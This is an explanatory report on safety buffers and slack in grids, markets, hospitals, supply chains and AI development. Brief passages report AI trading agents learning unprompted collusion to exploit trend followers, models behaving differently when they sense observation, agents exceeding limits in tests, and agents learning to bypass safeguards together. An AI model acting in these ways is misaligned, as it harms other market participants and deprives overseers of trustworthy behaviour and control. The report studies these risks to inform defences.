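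*The Dark Side of Flexibility* (Myrén, Afzal and Asplund, 2025) examined this risk for Sweden, whose reserves have to cover the largest single loss, up to 1,450 MW. A 2023 forecast put the country's flexible electricity resources, such as batteries and heat pumps, at 1,747 MW in 2025 and 8,000 MW in 2030. The paper's simulations suggested that an attacker who controlled enough of these resources might disrupt the national grid. To exceed 1,450 MW, the attacker would have needed more than four-fifths of the flexible capacity in 2025, but would need less than one-fifth by 2030 if the reserves stayed the same size.

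A blackout would not necessarily follow. Huang, Cardenas and Baldick argued in *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy* that earlier warnings about such attacks had left out the protections grids already have, including load shedding. Load shedding may still save a grid that has run out of reserves, but it works by cutting off customers, so an attacker who wanted only to cause disruption would have partly succeeded.

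*Protecting the Grid against MAD Attacks* describes methods for setting the output of power stations so that, even in the worst case, no line overloads immediately after an attacker changes demand, or operators can quickly clear the overloads. Regulators could also limit how much capacity one company may control remotely. If the limit is well below the largest loss the reserves cover, an intruder in one company's systems can't cause a loss that exceeds the reserves.

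### AI speculators that exploit trend followers

AI agents may learn to exploit other people's rules even if nobody tells them to. The economists Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji tested this in a simulated market. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) describes a market with a few well-informed speculators and many trend followers, who buy when prices rise and sell when they fall. It also had arbitrageurs, who had a limited ability to correct wrong prices.

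The speculators in the study were AI programs that learned by trial and error. They estimated how profitable each action was in each situation and updated the estimates after every trade. The programs also accounted for how a trade would change the market later.

When the asset's value rose, the programs learned to buy together and push the price well above that value, which drew in the trend followers. The programs then sold before the price fell back, profiting at the trend followers' expense. They did this without communicating or being told to cooperate.

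Cooperation of this kind is hard to sustain. Once the price is far too high, each speculator does better by selling before the others. If the price never gets that high, the others can do little to punish a speculator who didn't join in. The programs solved this with rules that depended on the price. *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026) describes a simpler version from the group's related work on collusion. In that work, programs learned to trade gently because an unexpected price move would cause the others to trade aggressively, which reduced everyone's profits.

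Economists have long known that rational speculators can profit by amplifying trends. The new finding is that programs can discover this strategy and coordinate on it by themselves. *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (2026) supports part of this finding by showing mathematically that learning agents can amplify trend followers in a different kind of market.

Researchers disagree about how far the result applies to real markets. Goldstein considers such experiments quite credible because the programs can't distinguish a simulation from a real market. That is reasonable for the simple learning programs his group used, but less so for language models. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, Brunnermeier (2026) cites tests in which some models behaved differently when there were signs that someone was watching. He also cites research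 by Anand and colleagues, who found that simple learning programs coordinate better than language models, which behave less predictably. The trading agents that firms use may therefore be less able to cooperate in this way.

The simulated speculators exploited trend followers, not a trading halt, but Brunnermeier argues that AI traders could exploit a halt rule too, by strengthening the rush towards the threshold, setting off a halt to shut out rivals, or taking positions that profit from the reopening auction. His argument is theoretical, but each strategy depends on predicting how others will respond to a published rule, which is close to what the simulated programs learned to do. A slow bubble might not trigger a halt, because LULD's price band moves with the price.

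Brunnermeier also describes 2026 reports from OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute of agents that exceeded their limits in tests. Researchers at SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, add that agents might learn to bypass their safeguards by interacting with each other, even if each one behaves well alone.

Agents could also set off each other's safeguards without any adversary. *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom* tells a fictional story in which customers' agents rush to leave a cloud company during an outage. Agents at other cloud companies mistake the rush for an attack and lock customers out, while trading agents exploit the turmoil. The story isn't evidence that this will happen, but AWS's safeguard made a similar kind of mistake in 2025 when it removed working equipment.

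### Defences and their limits

An aggregate limit makes splitting activity across accounts less useful. Suppose a payment service lets each of 1,000 accounts send $1,000 a day. Someone who controls 200 of them can send $200,000 a day. If the service also caps the total at $50,000 a day, the daily loss can't exceed that, but the attacker can use up the whole cap each morning and block everyone else. The service can reduce this problem by reserving a small allowance for each account, or by applying one limit to all accounts with the same owner. The second remedy requires the service to identify owners reliably, and it wouldn't catch speculators like those in Dou's simulation, who can belong to separate firms and never communicate.

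A random threshold makes it harder to act just before a buffer takes effect. If a halt always starts after a 7% fall, a trader can push the price down by 6.9% without causing one. If the exchange draws a new threshold between 5% and 9% each day, the same push causes a halt almost half the time. But a push of less than 5% still never causes a halt, and honest investors can't plan around a threshold they don't know. Keeping a fixed threshold secret works less well, because traders can learn something about it from every halt. Brunnermeier expects AI agents to work out hidden rules from how authorities behave, so he favours true randomness within published limits. He also suggests random auction times and less detailed public data, which would make it harder for colluding traders to see who had stopped cooperating.

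Controls that the agent can't alter prevent it from simply removing a limit. The Binance theft shows that these controls must be out of reach of the agent's tools and of anyone who takes those tools over. But someone must be able to adjust them, and that person becomes a target. A control the agent can't alter can also be too damaging to use. Brunnermeier calls a kill switch for AI trading partly an illusion, because AI traders may supply most of the market's ready buyers and sellers. Switching them off could leave other investors without protection against losses and force some to sell. He would make the switch more credible by keeping a separate, slower market for people, where trading could continue. However, splitting the market would make trading more expensive in normal times, and someone would have to keep the AI traders out of the slower market.

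Penalties work if the expected penalty is larger than the gain. If a manipulator gains $1 million and has a 10% chance of being caught, the fine must exceed $10 million, and a firm with $2 million can't pay it. Penalties also do little against thieves whom no court can reach. Fines do not deter an AI agent directly, so they have to give its owner a reason to control it. Goldstein notes that regulators usually look for communication or intent before they punish collusion, and his programs colluded without either. Brunnermeier suggests holding firms liable for the outcome and making them prove their innocence. This would cover such cases, but it could also punish firms whose agents merely reacted to the same news.

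Adversarial exercises, in which testers try to defeat a buffer, are the most direct way to find weaknesses. SIPRI's researchers want neutral test environments where agents from different companies can interact, because each developer mostly tests its own agents. Failed attacks in an exercise are only weak evidence that a buffer works. If 100 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 3% (at the 95% confidence level), and a real adversary may try something the testers did not think of. An AI agent that recognises the exercise might also behave better than it would in normal use.

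### Added cost or false assurance

The main argument for keeping imperfect buffers is that they make attacks slower and more expensive. The Binance attackers needed five months. If each month of preparation carried a 20% chance of discovery, the chance over five months would be 67%. Discovery would help only if the company then looked for everything else the attackers had reached. Despite his doubts, Brunnermeier thinks halts have helped contain flash crashes by giving people time to work out what is happening and slower buyers time to arrive.

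Critics worry that buffers make people feel safer than they are. Brunnermeier describes this effect with central banks. The more predictable their support is, the lower the risk appears, so investors borrow more and the financial system becomes more fragile. A company might likewise give an agent more money to manage because a halt or a reversal window has worked for years. If the buffer has faced only accidents, that record is weak evidence that it would work against an adversary. The buffer in the opening example covers 999 out of 1,000 accidents and none of the attacks.

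The critics are right about the record, but that is a reason to judge buffers differently rather than remove them. The New York Fed's checks kept about $850 million out of the thieves' hands, but nobody could have counted on that. A simulated attack is a better basis for deciding how much an agent may handle. The testers should know the rules, have months to prepare, and be allowed to start on the evening before a long weekend. The company can then set the agent's limits by how much the testers could have taken before anyone stopped them, instead of by the average loss from past accidents.

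## Keeping slack under competitive pressure

A company that sets an AI agent's limits after a demanding simulated attack may still relax them a year later. This can happen without anyone deciding to make the system dangerous, because each small cut in a buffer saves money immediately and usually causes no harm for a long time.

### Drift towards the boundary

The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen gave the best-known account of this process in *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997). He pictured an organisation working within three boundaries. It goes bankrupt if it crosses the first, its staff have more work than they can manage if it crosses the second, and it has an accident if it crosses the third.

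Managers avoid bankruptcy by cutting costs, and staff avoid overload by finding easier ways to work. Both responses push the organisation towards the third boundary. People get constant signals about the first two from monthly accounts and their own tiredness, but may get none about the third until they cross it.

Buffers make that boundary even harder to see. If someone disables one of a plant's three layers of protection, the plant runs as before and a little more cheaply. A second person, unaware of the first change, may then disable another. Rasmussen concluded that layered defences tend to weaken over time when cost pressure dominates.

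One of his examples was the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which sailed with its bow doors open and capsized outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987, killing 193 people. Different people had made the decisions about the ship's design, the harbour, the cargo and the timetable, and each decision made sense to the person making it. Captains had asked for a light on the bridge to show whether the doors were closed, but managers had refused.

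Accident histories like this one leave out the organisations that cut the same corners and had no accident, so they can't show how often drift leads to one. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* reproduces the drift in a simulation, but the simulation tests only whether the argument is consistent. Rasmussen's practical conclusion doesn't depend on how often drift causes accidents. In *Critical Issues in Industrial Risk Management*, he argued that managers under competition keep adapting, so they need visible indicators of where safe operation ends.

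### Hospitals with no spare beds

The American anaesthetist Richard Cook and Rasmussen applied the model to hospitals in a 2005 article, *"Going Solid"*. The title is slang from nuclear power. Reactors like those at Three Mile Island have a tank with steam above the water, and the steam acts as a cushion because it can be compressed. If water fills the tank, the system has "gone solid", and a small disturbance anywhere changes the pressure sharply. The Three Mile Island operators were trying to avoid this when they cut back the emergency water.

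Empty beds give a hospital slack. When intensive care is full, a surgical patient who needs a bed there can't leave the operating theatre until someone else leaves intensive care, and that person may be waiting for a bed on an ordinary ward. A late discharge on one floor then delays surgery on another. The hospital has become tightly coupled without any change to its equipment or rules.

High occupancy in an intensive care unit can also raise occupancy further. *Reimagining the Intensive Care Unit as a Complex Adaptive System* describes how higher occupancy increases the staff's workload and weakens infection control. Patients who catch infections stay longer, which keeps more beds occupied.

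Spare beds protect a hospital against shortages, though they are easy to mistake for waste. Suppose an intensive care unit needs 16 beds on average, and the number needed each day follows a Poisson distribution, as it would if patients fell ill independently. With 24 beds, a third are empty on an average day, and the unit runs short on about 2% of days, or eight days a year. Cutting to 20 beds raises that to 13% of days, or 48 a year, and cutting to 18 raises it to 26%. Shortages would be worse in an epidemic, because patients would no longer fall ill independently.

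### Who pays for slack

Competition adds another problem, because the owner of a reserve pays its full cost while others share the benefit. Suppose two companies process card payments for the same shops. When one breaks down, its customers switch to the other and overload it, so spare capacity at either company protects both. In this example, a spare data centre costs its owner $3 million a year and cuts each company's expected losses by $2 million a year.

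The table shows what the first company gains each year, in millions of dollars, compared with a market in which neither has a reserve:

| | Rival keeps its reserve | Rival cuts its reserve |
|---|---|---|
| Company keeps its reserve | +1 | −1 |
| Company cuts its reserve | +2 | 0 |

Both companies do better if both keep a reserve than if neither does. But whatever its rival does, each company gains $1 million by dropping its reserve, because it saves $3 million and loses protection worth only $2 million. If both reason this way, neither keeps a reserve.

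The two companies might both keep their reserves if each could see what the other was doing and threatened to match any cut. If the rival notices a cut after a year, the company that made it gains $1 million once and then loses $1 million every year. But a company can easily neglect an idle data centre without its rival noticing. If the rival takes ten years to find out, the company gains $10 million before the losses begin. Shops and shoppers also benefit from the reserves without paying for them, so even two companies that cooperate may keep too little in reserve.

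### Just-in-time supply, 2020 to 2022

Toyota developed just-in-time production in the decades after the Second World War. Parts arrive shortly before workers need them, which saves storage costs. The method spread widely, and the Covid-19 pandemic tested it.

Carmakers cancelled orders for computer chips in spring 2020, expecting a long slump. Chipmakers sold the capacity to electronics companies, and when demand for cars recovered within months, the carmakers had to wait. The consultancy AlixPartners estimated in September 2021 that the shortage would reduce car production by 7.7 million vehicles that year. A US Commerce Department survey found that the typical chip buyer held 40 days' supply in 2019 but less than five in 2021. Part of that fall happened because buyers used up their stock during the shortage.

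Even a modest stock lasts a long time if deliveries shrink rather than stop. If deliveries fall by a fraction s, a stock of D days' use lasts D/s days. With a 10% fall, a five-day stock lasts 50 days and a 40-day stock lasts 400.

Toyota itself changed course after the 2011 earthquake in Japan and asked suppliers to hold two to six months' worth of chips. This reserve kept its factories running in early 2021 while rivals cut production. That September, however, Covid-19 outbreaks closed suppliers in South-East Asia for longer than the reserve could cover, and Toyota reduced its planned output by 40%.

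In *Supply Shocks in Supply Chains* (2022), Lafrogne-Joussier, Martin and Mejean studied French firms that bought parts from China just before its first lockdown. Firms with larger inventories coped better, but firms that bought from several countries did not clearly cope better. Holding stock seems to have helped more than having alternative suppliers.

### Reserve margins and data centres

A power grid can lose slack through rising demand, even if no power station closes. In the earlier example of a grid with 60 GW of capacity and a 50 GW peak, 5 GW of new data centres would cut the reserve margin from 20% to 9%.

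NERC's latest ten-year forecast, the *2025 Long-Term Reliability Assessment*, projects that peak summer demand in North America will grow by 224 GW by 2035. In 2022, NERC forecast ten-year growth of only 55 GW. New data centres account for most of the increase, according to Utility Dive, and the areas at high risk of insufficient reserves include Texas, much of the Midwest and PJM's territory.

These forecasts may be too gloomy. Grid Strategies, a consultancy, agrees that margins are tightening but notes that NERC assumes less new generation than other forecasters do. The near-term outlook has also improved. The grid gained 58 GW of summer capacity before summer 2026, and NERC flagged four areas as at risk, down from six a year earlier, Utility Dive reported. NERC expects higher winter demand in 21 of 23 regions in its newest assessment, published on 18 November 2026, but finds the supply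 outlook better than before (Skinner, 2026, *New Data Centers Will Add Pressure to US Power Grid This Winter*).

The reserve margin on paper also overstates the slack if plants break down more often. DiGangi (2026), in *Deployable reserves shrinking as coal, gas forced outage rates rise*, reports that the energy lost because US plants were unavailable rose in 2025 by 39.8 terawatt-hours for coal and 19.1 terawatt-hours for gas. Together, these increases are equivalent to losing another 6.7 GW of capacity for the whole year.

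In the worst case of a study for Pennsylvania's utility regulator, PJM would have so little slack that it would run short of power on more than 13 days a year, over 100 times as often as its planning standard allows (DiGangi, 2026, *PJM faces 2030 reliability crisis if data center load growth continues*). This case assumes that demand keeps growing and supply does not keep up, and either could change before 2030.

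### The speed race in trading

Competition on speed removes slack time from markets. In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015), the economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim studied two investments that both follow the S&P 500, one traded in Chicago and the other in New York. When the price of one moves first, a fast trader can profit by trading the other before its price catches up. These opportunities lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011. Greater speed changed which traders earned the profit from each opportunity, but the amount stayed about the same.

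The race arises because exchanges process orders one at a time. Suppose ten equally fast firms trade a share, and one is offering to sell it at $100 when news raises the share's value to $101. That firm tries to cancel its offer while the other nine try to buy. The first message to arrive wins, so the seller loses nine times out of ten. Sellers cover such losses by charging everyone slightly more.

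Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill measured these races on the London Stock Exchange in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (2022). Races in the shares of the largest companies happened about once a minute and typically lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second. Races accounted for about a fifth of trading volume. The economists estimated that eliminating them would reduce the cost of trading by 17%.

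Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed frequent batch auctions, in which an exchange would collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second, treat them all as simultaneous, and carry out the trades at a single price. A firm that is a tenth of a millisecond faster than its rivals would then benefit only if news arrived in the last tenth of a millisecond before an auction, or one time in a thousand. Firms that want the same shares would have to compete on price instead of speed. A tenth of a second would still be too short for a human supervisor to step in.

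Few exchanges have adopted the idea fully. Cboe Europe runs short auctions alongside ordinary trading. Taiwan's exchange held auctions every few seconds for years but switched to continuous trading in March 2020. In a later paper, Budish, Lee and Shim argued that exchanges are reluctant partly because they earn money by selling fast connections and data to the firms in the race.

Some exchanges have tried small deliberate delays, called speed bumps. The US exchange IEX sends orders through 38 miles of coiled cable, which delays them by 350 millionths of a second. This gives IEX time to update certain orders before a faster trader can exploit an old price. IEX is still operating but handles a small share of US trading. NYSE American copied the delay in 2017 and dropped it about two years later.

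In 2015 the Canadian exchange TSX Alpha began delaying most orders that accept an existing offer by one to three milliseconds. *The Value of a Millisecond* (2017) found that trading became more expensive across the whole market, because traders who posted offers on Alpha could avoid bad trades, which then fell on traders at other exchanges. But *Speed Segmentation on Exchanges* (2018), by Bank of Canada researchers, found no effect on overall trading costs. A delay on one exchange can therefore help that exchange without ending the race for speed. In 2020 the SEC rejected a similar one-sided delay that Cboe proposed for one of its US exchanges.

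### When a buffer invites more risk

People may also use up a buffer by taking more risk. In the early 1980s, a taxi company in Munich fitted some of its cars with anti-lock brakes. Over three years, these taxis had about as many accidents as the others, and their drivers braked more sharply. The brakes worked, but the drivers apparently responded by driving more aggressively.

The effect is not universal. In a study of US seat-belt laws, Cohen and Einav (2003) found that belts saved lives, with no significant sign that drivers became more careless. One difference may be that better brakes change how a car handles on every trip, while a belt does nothing noticeable until a crash.

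If a reversal window recovers half of what a faulty agent spends, and the company then doubles the agent's spending limit, the expected loss is the same as it was without the window. The extra work the agent does may be worth having, but the company shouldn't also count the window as a safety improvement.

### Pressure to remove human approval

Human approval is often the most expensive buffer around an AI agent. If an agent takes 500 actions a day and someone spends two minutes checking each, the checks take nearly 17 hours a day, enough work for about two full-time employees. A competitor that skips the checks saves the wages and serves its customers sooner.

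A clean record makes it easier to argue for removing checks, even when it doesn't show that they are unnecessary. Suppose an AI agent's actions require approval, and it makes a serious error once in 100,000 actions on average. If it takes 90,000 actions in six months, the chance of no serious error is e^(−0.9), or about 41%. A manager could easily see that six months of approvals caught nothing and conclude that they are useless.

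An approval step can also weaken without being removed. According to Scientific American, Anthropic said that Claude writes more than 80% of the code merged into its systems, and that its engineers ship about eight times as much code per quarter as they did a few years ago. If those engineers spent the same total time on review as before, each line would get about an eighth as much. Automatic checks can make up some of the difference, but they may share the faults of the model that wrote the code.

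### Anthropic's delay and waiting period

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The delay was mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches human intentions. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, and that it would last longer if safety progress was unsatisfactory, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

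The second measure is an experimental waiting period. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. He compared the idea to "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop", as quoted in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026). In the terms used for the warehouse, the wait adds time between rounds but doesn't necessarily lower the loop gain.

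In Lifland's *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The group also estimates that if the 14-day wait stayed in force as AI took over AI research, it would postpone full automation of that research by about two weeks and full automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

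Gould and Bostock used the same group's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) by 37 days, and a 60-day wait by 126 days. The effect is limited because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Both estimates come from one model, so their similarity doesn't confirm either. But they are far below the "extra year or two" that Amodei earlier said could greatly reduce the risk.

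The training delay may still be useful as time for security work, which these estimates don't measure. Outsiders can't easily tell how much the company gave up. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic had just finished a pretraining run and moved its computers to the next stage of work, as it would have done anyway.

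Amodei calls a six-week delay very substantial, because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic leads a rival by three months, the delay uses up half its lead. The mathematician Olle Häggström disagrees in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), comparing the 14-day wait to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon at 85 km/h instead of 90.

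Amodei's case for acting alone rests on what he calls a race to the top. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had attracted them to Anthropic, and he says those companies almost always became more interested in that practice. In the example of the payment companies, a reserve would pay for itself if it also attracted customers or better staff worth more than $1 million a year. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, so investors evidently didn't punish the company, though one day's price movement doesn't show why they bought.

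Reputation is less reliable when a rival can gain a large lead by skipping the practice. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts Amodei's warning about commercial pressure but questions whether the industry should be allowed to police itself, noting that Anthropic was then winning the race.

### When slack is waste

Some slack is waste. In the intensive care example, suppose each staffed bed costs $400,000 a year. The unit needs its 24th bed on about 13 days a year, so that bed costs about $30,000 per day of use. It would need a 30th bed for less than half a day a year, at nearly $1 million per day of use. The hospital would probably save more lives by spending the $400,000 for the 30th bed on vaccines or ambulances.

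Large stocks can also hide faults. If a factory discovers a defect only when workers use the parts, it may have 40 days' worth of bad parts with a 40-day stock, but only five days' worth with a five-day stock. Toyota valued low stocks partly because they exposed problems quickly. Firms that overreact to a shortage also create waste. The US retailer Target's profit fell by about 90% in the second quarter of 2022 as it cut prices to clear excess stock.

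Delaying a useful product can lead to deaths. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei wrote that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If AI speeds up medical research as much as he expects, a year's delay will harm people who would otherwise have recovered.

These are good arguments against holding as much slack as possible, but they don't show that competing firms hold the right amount. A firm weighs the cost of a reserve only against its own losses, so it may cut slack that is worth far more overall than it costs, as both payment companies do.

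### Comparing the remedies

In the payment example, any measure that removes the $1 million gain from cutting a reserve is enough to keep it:

| Remedy | Effect on the two companies | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory minimum | A fine above $1 million a year makes cutting unprofitable | Rules can be rigid or out of date |
| Payment for reserves | A payment above $1 million a year makes keeping profitable | The reserve may fail when needed |
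| Liability | Paying for the rival's extra losses raises the cost of cutting by $2 million | A bankrupt firm can't pay |
| Shared halt | Both stop together, so neither loses customers to the other | A rival outside the rule keeps going |
| Audit | Each learns of a cut within a year instead of ten | Information alone may change nothing |

A mandatory minimum suits slack that regulators can measure, such as a bank's cash or a grid's spare capacity, but firms must be allowed to use that slack. The economist Charles Goodhart told of a traveller who arrives at a station late at night and sees one taxi. The driver can't take him because local rules require one taxi to be at the station at all times. *Know Your Client and Know Your Team*, a study of how nurses move patients between services, warns that overly strict rules also encourage violations.

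PJM holds auctions in advance to pay power plants to be available. The price rose from $29 per megawatt per day for the year beginning in June 2024 to $333 for the year beginning in June 2027. The later price was the maximum allowed. Even so, that auction, held in December 2025, fell about 6,600 MW short of PJM's target because new plants take years to build. Paying plants also doesn't guarantee that they will deliver. Nearly a quarter of PJM's generating capacity was unavailable at the worst point of a winter storm in December 2022, and PJM charged about $1.8 billion in penalties to the plants that had failed to deliver.

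Liability lets each firm choose the cheapest way to prevent harm, so it works well for a faulty refund agent whose owner can pay for the damage. It works poorly for a rare disaster that would cost more than the firm is worth, or for a cascade in which nobody can say whose agent caused which loss.

When LULD pauses trading in a share, the pause applies on every US exchange, so no exchange loses business by stopping. AI companies have no equivalent shared halt. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) after earlier slowdowns that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of one-off decisions. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would require a slowdown of years, much longer than the US lead over China, so it would probably also require an agreement with China.

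Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies disclose how they use their computing power and that an independent auditor check the figures. A cap would then limit the share used to make models more capable. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay the fastest phase of AI progress by a year, far longer than Anthropic's measures would.

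The choice of measurement matters because companies will adapt to it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, support such limits but warn that developers could game them. For example, a developer might build a very capable model that never uses the letter Z, so that it scores badly on ordinary text.

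Audits make the other remedies easier to enforce if the auditors test the slack themselves. A company can report that a person approves every payment even if that person spends only two seconds on each. Auditors can plant errors to see whether the person catches them, as Reid and colleagues suggest. They can also start a spare power plant on a freezing morning to see whether it runs.
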